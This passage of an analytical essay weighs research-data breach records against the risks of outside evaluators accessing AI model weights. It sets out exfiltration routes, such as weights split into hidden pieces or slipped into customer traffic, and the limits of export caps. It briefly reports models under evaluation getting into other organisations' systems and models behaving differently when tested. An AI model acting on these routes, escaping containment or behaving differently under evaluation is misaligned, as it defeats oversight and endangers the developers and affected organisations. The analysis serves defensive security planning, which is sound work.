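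ADRN had good reasons for some of its severity. An immediate suspension can stop a leak before anyone understands its cause, whereas UK Biobank left its whole platform open for nine days after the tip. ADRN also told other data services about its penalties, so a banned researcher could not simply apply elsewhere. That gave custodians some benefits of a shared register, though the policy made no provision for publishing incidents. But the immediate consequences of a report also fell on innocent colleagues, including people on other projects, which gave research teams a reason to deal with incidents without reporting them.

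In recent years NIH has often spared researchers who reported themselves, but its earlier decisions gave researchers less reason to come forward. One dbGaP user realised that his or her research had gone beyond the approved request and told NIH, which suspended the user for three months. Self-reporting apparently did not reduce the penalty, since NIH gave the same one in four other cases of research outside the request, none of which mentions a self-report.

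Leniency encourages reports only if researchers know about it in advance. The case summaries NIH itself has published stop in 2018, so a researcher who looks them up today will find that people who reported themselves were suspended for two, three and six months. NIH could correct this impression by publishing its more recent decisions or by promising a lighter penalty in its terms of access.

### The argument from researchers' motives

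Felix Ritchie, an economist who helped write the first detailed description of the Five Safes, and other specialists in data access are more optimistic. They argue that genuine researchers rarely have a motive to misuse confidential data. Researchers look for patterns across thousands of people and are usually not interested in any one person's identity. If caught, they would also lose the access to data that their careers depend on. Ritchie and the others therefore expect most breaches to be mistakes or shortcuts, and think custodians should rely more on training and good working relationships than on defences against deliberate misuse.

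If this is right, honest users would report more of their failures, because people are more willing to admit mistakes than crimes. The unreported failures would seldom involve anyone trying to harm participants.

Many of the recorded failures appear to be mistakes rather than deliberate misuse. NIH itself caused nearly a third of the 38 early dbGaP violations, and submitters' errors account for most of another group. The case descriptions mention no sale or attempt to re-identify anyone. GSK's audit found poor security and poor records, not theft. Most of the researchers who uploaded UK Biobank's data with their code seem to have done so by accident.

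But researchers have motives to break rules even if they have none to harm participants. Research beyond the approved request was the most common kind of dbGaP violation by users, with seven cases, and several other users published or presented results before an embargo ended. A scientist can gain from an extra finding or from being first, and keeping a copy of the data past its deadline saves time if a reviewer asks for another analysis. UK Biobank reports that some researchers used its data for purposes that would not count as health research. Some of these breaches may have been misunderstandings, but an ambitious and otherwise honest person might commit such breaches knowingly.

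The Xianyu sales were clearly deliberate. A defender of Ritchie's view could point out that, according to two of the hospitals, the people who exported the data were not approved researchers. This is a fair defence of researchers' character but a weaker defence of the regime, because those people used approved researchers' accounts. Organisations also have their own motives, and Virgin Care's refusal to delete patient data was deliberate.

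The record also underrepresents deliberate violations, because someone who emails the wrong file may report it the same day, while someone who sells a file will try to hide it. Suppose users make 100 mistakes and commit 50 deliberate violations, and the custodian learns of 30% of the mistakes and 2% of the deliberate violations. It will know of 30 mistakes and one deliberate violation, so mistakes will make up 97% of the incidents it knows about but only two-thirds of those that occurred. We would therefore expect a record made up almost entirely of mistakes whether deliberate misuse is rare or fairly common.

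Ritchie's argument is still plausible for university researchers working with data that have little resale value, because it rests on their incentives as well as on a count of past breaches. It is weaker where a file has a ready buyer or where many people can use one account. An innocent motive also does not limit the damage. One of the files that researchers accidentally exposed contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, and anyone who downloaded it could have intended to misuse it.

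## What the record implies for outside access to model weights

AI safety researchers want access to model weights for much the same reason that economists want microdata. With the weights, researchers can go beyond questioning a model and reading its answers. They can study the calculations behind an answer, or retrain the model to test for abilities it does not normally show. In 2024 the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need this access, and discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

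Developers of closed models withhold the weights partly because their other safeguards depend on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. Once outsiders hold the weights, "those safeguards are gone", as the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

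### Proposals and commitments for outside access

The arrangements for sharing data have close equivalents for model weights. Under remote execution, outsiders design a test and the company runs it. In a controlled environment, which some proposals call an enclave, outsiders work with the model on the company's machines and take away only checked results. Under licensed download, outsiders receive the weights themselves.

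Until recently, outside testers mostly had something like remote execution. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company gave outside laboratories secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5, which are versions saved during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model from outside is not enough, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. To examine procedures, evaluators mainly need access to staff, logs and internal documents. They most need access to the weights when they suspect that a model recognises their tests, because its answers are then a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

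In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

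METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has since received wider access, which Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its layers). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks and keeps the team separate from its colleagues at METR.

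On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower pilots with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will send a team for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI will supply the devices and must approve each member of the team.

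Several safety researchers thought that OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but agreed that they fell short of the promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

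Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given outsiders a copy of its weights. METR's team probably cannot open Anthropic's weight files, because they record the size of every layer and would reveal much of the architecture that Anthropic withholds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", but access to a checkpoint can mean running the model without handling the file. The company Goodfire, which will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, may come closest to working with the weights directly.

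These programmes therefore resemble a controlled environment with a few invited visitors. They differ from a research data centre because the companies choose the visitors.

### Known leaks of weights

The best-known leak of weights followed a licensed download. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, as UK Biobank did for its data, but could not remove the copies people had already made. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model Mistral had shared with that customer.

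Both cases are good evidence against sending valuable weights to outsiders under contract, but they are not evidence about controlled environments, where users never receive the file. There appears to be no public case of an embedded evaluator leaking weights, but so few people have had such access, for so short a time, that even a poor system could have had no leaks.

There also appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief could run the model privately for years, and the company might not notice the theft since it would still have its own copy.

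The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined the risk of theft in 2024. It described 38 ways of attacking a company to get its weights, and defined five levels of security according to the attackers that each should withstand:

| RAND's level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
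| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought no company could reach level 5 at the time without help from national security agencies. It advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and harden the software staff use to work with them. Google DeepMind has since used RAND's levels as a reference in its safety framework. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced new protections for its weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. These are the companies' own accounts, and UK Biobank also described its controls as following the Five Safes while nobody inspected its exports. Outsiders would therefore learn much more from an independent attempt to break in than from another policy document.

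A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without touching its weights, by asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing it on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The imitation may be weaker than the original. But if the accusation is right, rivals have already extracted some of what the weights contain through ordinary queries, and tighter security around the weights would not have stopped them.

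### Recorded failures applied to weights

The failures in the data record would not all carry over to weights. The table assumes a controlled environment unless it mentions downloads.

| Failure | Would it recur with weights? | Main control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Yes | Physical security keys and on-site machines | Strong that people share logins |
| Retained copies | Yes with downloads | Never hand over the file | Strong, and includes leaks of weights |
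| Careless upload | Rarely for whole models, often for code and transcripts | No open connection to the internet | Strong for small files, weak for weights |
| Disguised exports | Yes, but much more slowly | A cap on total exports | One well-documented case with data |
| Disclosive outputs | Yes, mainly for abilities and design secrets | Limits on queries, and review of reports | Demonstrated attacks |

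An evaluator with six weeks to finish a study has the same reasons as other researchers to lend a colleague her login. Criminals also try to get into AI systems. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that a decoy the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service received more than 127,000 outside requests. Most were scans for usable models, attempts with stolen keys or probes for configuration files. These attackers wanted someone else to pay for their computing, so the figure does not measure the danger to weights. It does show that attackers are using stolen credentials for AI services.

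A physical security key is harder to share than a login code, which a UK Biobank account holder could read aloud to a colleague. If the key works only with a company laptop in the company's building, anyone who borrows it must also be admitted to the building. Anthropic and OpenAI already provide hardware and workspace, so they could enforce these restrictions for a few dozen visitors much more easily than UK Biobank could for 22,000 researchers around the world.

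A controlled environment leaves no copy of the weights on an evaluator's laptop after a project ends, so it should avoid UK Biobank's problem of 700 unconfirmed deletions. Evaluators will still remember what they saw. A training method may fit in one sentence, and nobody can verify that a person has forgotten it. The closest parallel in the research data record is a researcher who recognises a neighbour in a dataset. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols.

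A researcher who posts code on GitHub might well upload a configuration file, a transcript or a login key with it by accident. She is very unlikely to upload a leading model that way, because GitHub refuses ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes. The risk is higher for small models, and on sites built to host large model files, where a researcher could mark a private folder as public by mistake. A controlled environment with no open internet connection prevents such accidents during the project. A checker should still read any code and notebooks that leave the environment, because they can contain details of the model's design.

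Small alterations were enough to get a table off UK Biobank's platform, but a file of model weights would be harder to disguise because it is enormous. Renaming the file or rearranging its numbers would not make it much smaller, so a simple size limit would catch it. A patient thief could instead cut it into thousands of pieces and hide them among ordinary results. The pieces would be hard to spot in research on a model's internals, where results are often long lists of unexplained numbers and a checker could not easily tell an encrypted piece of the weights from a compressed set of measurements.

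Approved outputs can also reveal part of a model directly. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used reasoning like that of the DataSHIELD attack to recover the final layer of two small commercial language models from OpenAI, spending under $20 on queries to each. The final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody appears to have recovered a whole large model this way. Less precise answers and limits on unusual queries make the attack harder but, as with DataSHIELD, also hinder some legitimate research.

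Reviewing outputs also creates a conflict of interest that statistical offices rarely face. A checker at a statistical office has no stake in whether a study finds that unemployment causes heart attacks, but a company reviewing a report on its own safety has a large stake in the conclusion, and the detail it wants to remove may be the evidence for that conclusion. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

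The two companies handle this conflict differently. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that are still internal. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for controlling much of what the assessors examine and for setting different terms for each. A checker employed by neither the company nor the assessor could look for trade secrets and pieces of weights without a stake in the findings. The board committee is a step towards that, although it is part of OpenAI's own organisation.

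### A cap on exports

The best technical argument for optimism is that weights are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. If a controlled environment lets out at most 100 megabytes a day, the time needed to remove the whole model is

1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per day = 10,000 days,

or about 27 years. By then the model would probably be worthless. The same cap would do little for patient data, since a table of diagnosis codes for all of UK Biobank's participants could be out in two days.

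A partial copy of a model's weights is also much less useful to a thief than a partial copy of health records. Someone who takes 1% of UK Biobank's participants' records has the full medical details of 5,000 people, but 1% of a model's weights will not run. A custodian can therefore take a year to notice a slow theft of weights and still prevent nearly all of the harm, whereas a slow theft of health records does harm from the first day.

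The 27-year figure depends on several assumptions. A thief could halve the time by compressing the weights to 4 bits each, usually with a modest loss of quality. If the cap applied to each account instead of the whole environment, 50 accounts working together would need 200 days. Smaller models would also take less time to steal. The smallest LLaMA, with seven billion parameters, would take 35 days at 4 bits.

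The cap also doesn't protect small secrets, such as a description of the architecture or the training method, which would fit in an email. Text takes up little space too. At six bytes per word, 100 megabytes holds about 17 million words of English. Over a four-month project, someone could remove two billion words of a model's answers without breaking the limit, and a competitor could use them to train an imitation of the model, a process called distillation. Transluce's team will also be able to read the raw reasoning that models produce before they answer, which companies often hide from customers and which could be especially useful for distillation.

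A cap's most serious limitation is that it slows only the traffic that passes through it. It does not stop someone who removes a disk, an administrator who can switch it off, or an attacker who reaches the weights elsewhere. Companies also keep their weights on the servers that answer customers, and those servers could not work under a limit of 100 megabytes a day. If ten million customers each received ten kilobytes of text a day, the servers would send out 100 gigabytes a day, equal to the whole terabyte of weights every ten days. A sensible thief would try to hide the weights in that traffic rather than take them from the evaluators' environment.

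The cap would also inconvenience researchers. If a model represents each word at one layer by 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, one word takes up 20 kilobytes, and 5,000 words fill the daily allowance. Researchers who study the internals of models would have to do most of their analysis in the controlled environment and export only charts and short tables. UK Biobank made exemptions for scientists who could not do their work on its platform. An AI company would face the same pressure, and a few generous exemptions could undo the protection.

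### Cumulative risk over many projects

A low risk per project can add up to a high risk for the programme as a whole. Suppose each outside project has a 0.1% chance of leading to the loss of the complete weights. If projects fail independently, the chance of at least one loss over 200 projects is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 = 18%.

Over 1,000 projects it is 63%.

The same failure rate might be acceptable for data. If each failure exposed 1,000 of the 500,000 people in a database, 200 projects would on average lead to 0.2 failures and expose 200 people. That is bad for those people, but the custodian can fix the fault and keep the other records confidential. If a model's weights leak in full, fixing the fault afterwards can't protect any part of that model.

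To keep the total risk over 200 projects below 1%, a company would need to keep the risk per project below about one in 20,000. A clean record could hardly establish this, because by the rule of three it would take about 60,000 projects without a loss, and the company would have to be sure of noticing every theft. Any claim to such a low rate would have to be based on how the system works and on attempts to break it.

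The 0.1% is an assumption, and its resemblance to NIH's violation rate is a coincidence. The five exposures among NIH's 42,292 approved requests give a rate of 0.012%, or a 2.3% chance of at least one exposure over 200 projects. If NIH learned of only one exposure in ten, that chance would be 21%. Neither percentage is a forecast for weights, because dbGaP's users downloaded their data and none of the five cases was a loss of the whole database. But the gap between them shows that uncertainty about detection alone can raise a risk from a level many people would accept to one few would accept.

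If all the projects share one environment, they do not fail independently, so the total risk depends more on whether that environment has a serious flaw than on the number of projects.

### Threats that the data record cannot test

The known culprits in research data cases are mostly careless researchers, badly organised companies and a few opportunists. A state that wanted a leading model could bribe or threaten an evaluator, place an agent in a small nonprofit, or break into the nonprofit's computers and wait for someone to bring back something useful. RAND's two highest security levels are meant for defending against such attackers. Some may have stolen research data without anyone noticing, but the known cases include too little about attackers of this kind to show whether the usual controls would stop them.

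A company could test its defences by putting a worthless file the same size as its model weights in the evaluators' environment and paying a skilled team to get it out, with and without an insider's help. The result would apply only to the methods the team tried, but it would still be better evidence than a statistical office's record of no known disclosures, however long.

Model weights would also be worth far more to a buyer than most research data. Felix Ritchie's optimism about researchers' motives applies mainly to data with little resale value. AI companies are seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars, and a competitor or a government might pay an enormous sum for one of their best models. If an evaluator expected to earn £1.5 million over the rest of her career, a buyer could offer ten times as much. A ban from future access would then be a weak deterrent, though prosecution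 might still be a strong one. Vetting helps exclude people with obvious conflicts of interest, but vetters cannot predict how someone will respond to a future offer.

Another difference is that a model can act. A table of diagnoses cannot leave a server by itself, while evaluators often have to let a model write and run programs to find out what it will do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under evaluation had got into other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

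None of the Five Safes was designed to restrict the behaviour of the thing being studied. A controlled environment for weights has to guard against the model's own actions as well as protect the model. Operators can run the model's programs on a separate machine from the one that stores its weights, give the model no working passwords, and cut off the network completely instead of relying on settings that someone might get wrong.

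Evaluators may also bring their own AI agents. Outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI in 2026 had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to agents, though they considered them less reliable than human researchers. If such an agent works under an evaluator's login, the log will show her name next to actions she never saw, a weakness that UK Biobank's logs also had.

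### Whether weights are easier to protect than records

The best case for optimism starts with the small number of people involved. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo Research will have six at OpenAI, while tens of thousands of researchers have used UK Biobank's data. A company can give six people their own desks, laptops and supervisors. Six evaluators also add little to the risk from insiders. If 500 employees could already reach the weights, and an evaluator were as risky as an employee, that risk would rise by about 1%.

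Evaluators also have little need to take weights away. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or refute particular safety claims by the developer. This work produces a reasoned judgement with some supporting evidence, which a checker can read in an afternoon, whereas a statistician may need hundreds of tables checked.

Companies have a stronger interest in protecting weights than custodians have in protecting data. A leak of medical records mainly hurts the patients, but a leak of weights also hurts the company, which loses its product. Weights also lose their value over time, whereas a diagnosis can stay sensitive for life. A stolen model matters much less once anyone can download a better one. The Chinese company Moonshot says its best openly available model still trails the leading closed ones but outperforms some of them on certain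 tasks.

The case against is that the pilots are unlikely to stay so small, even if most of this is true of them now. OpenAI expects its partnerships to deepen, Transluce intends to return in 2027 with broader access, and Anthropic is talking to several more organisations. Many researchers would welcome this growth, since narrow access weakens evaluations. But each new team needs accounts, equipment and probably some exceptions to the rules, so the cumulative risk rises with every project. It would rise faster if evaluators moved from querying models to working with the weights directly.

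A company might spend less on security than the public would want, because it would not suffer all the harm from a stolen model. If criminals used the model to attack hospitals, for example, most of the harm would fall on the hospitals. A company might also cite security to avoid scrutiny. Apollo Research's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of security risks, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a document because releasing it would be risky or because it is embarrassing.

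Having a small team work on company premises keeps most of the advantages that make weights easier to protect than records: the file is too large to slip out, the visitors do not need it, and someone can watch the exit. Admitting hundreds of outside teams through remote logins would keep only the advantage of size, and would depend heavily on nobody relaxing the cap on outgoing data. Sending out copies would lose the advantage of size too, because users would already have the whole file.
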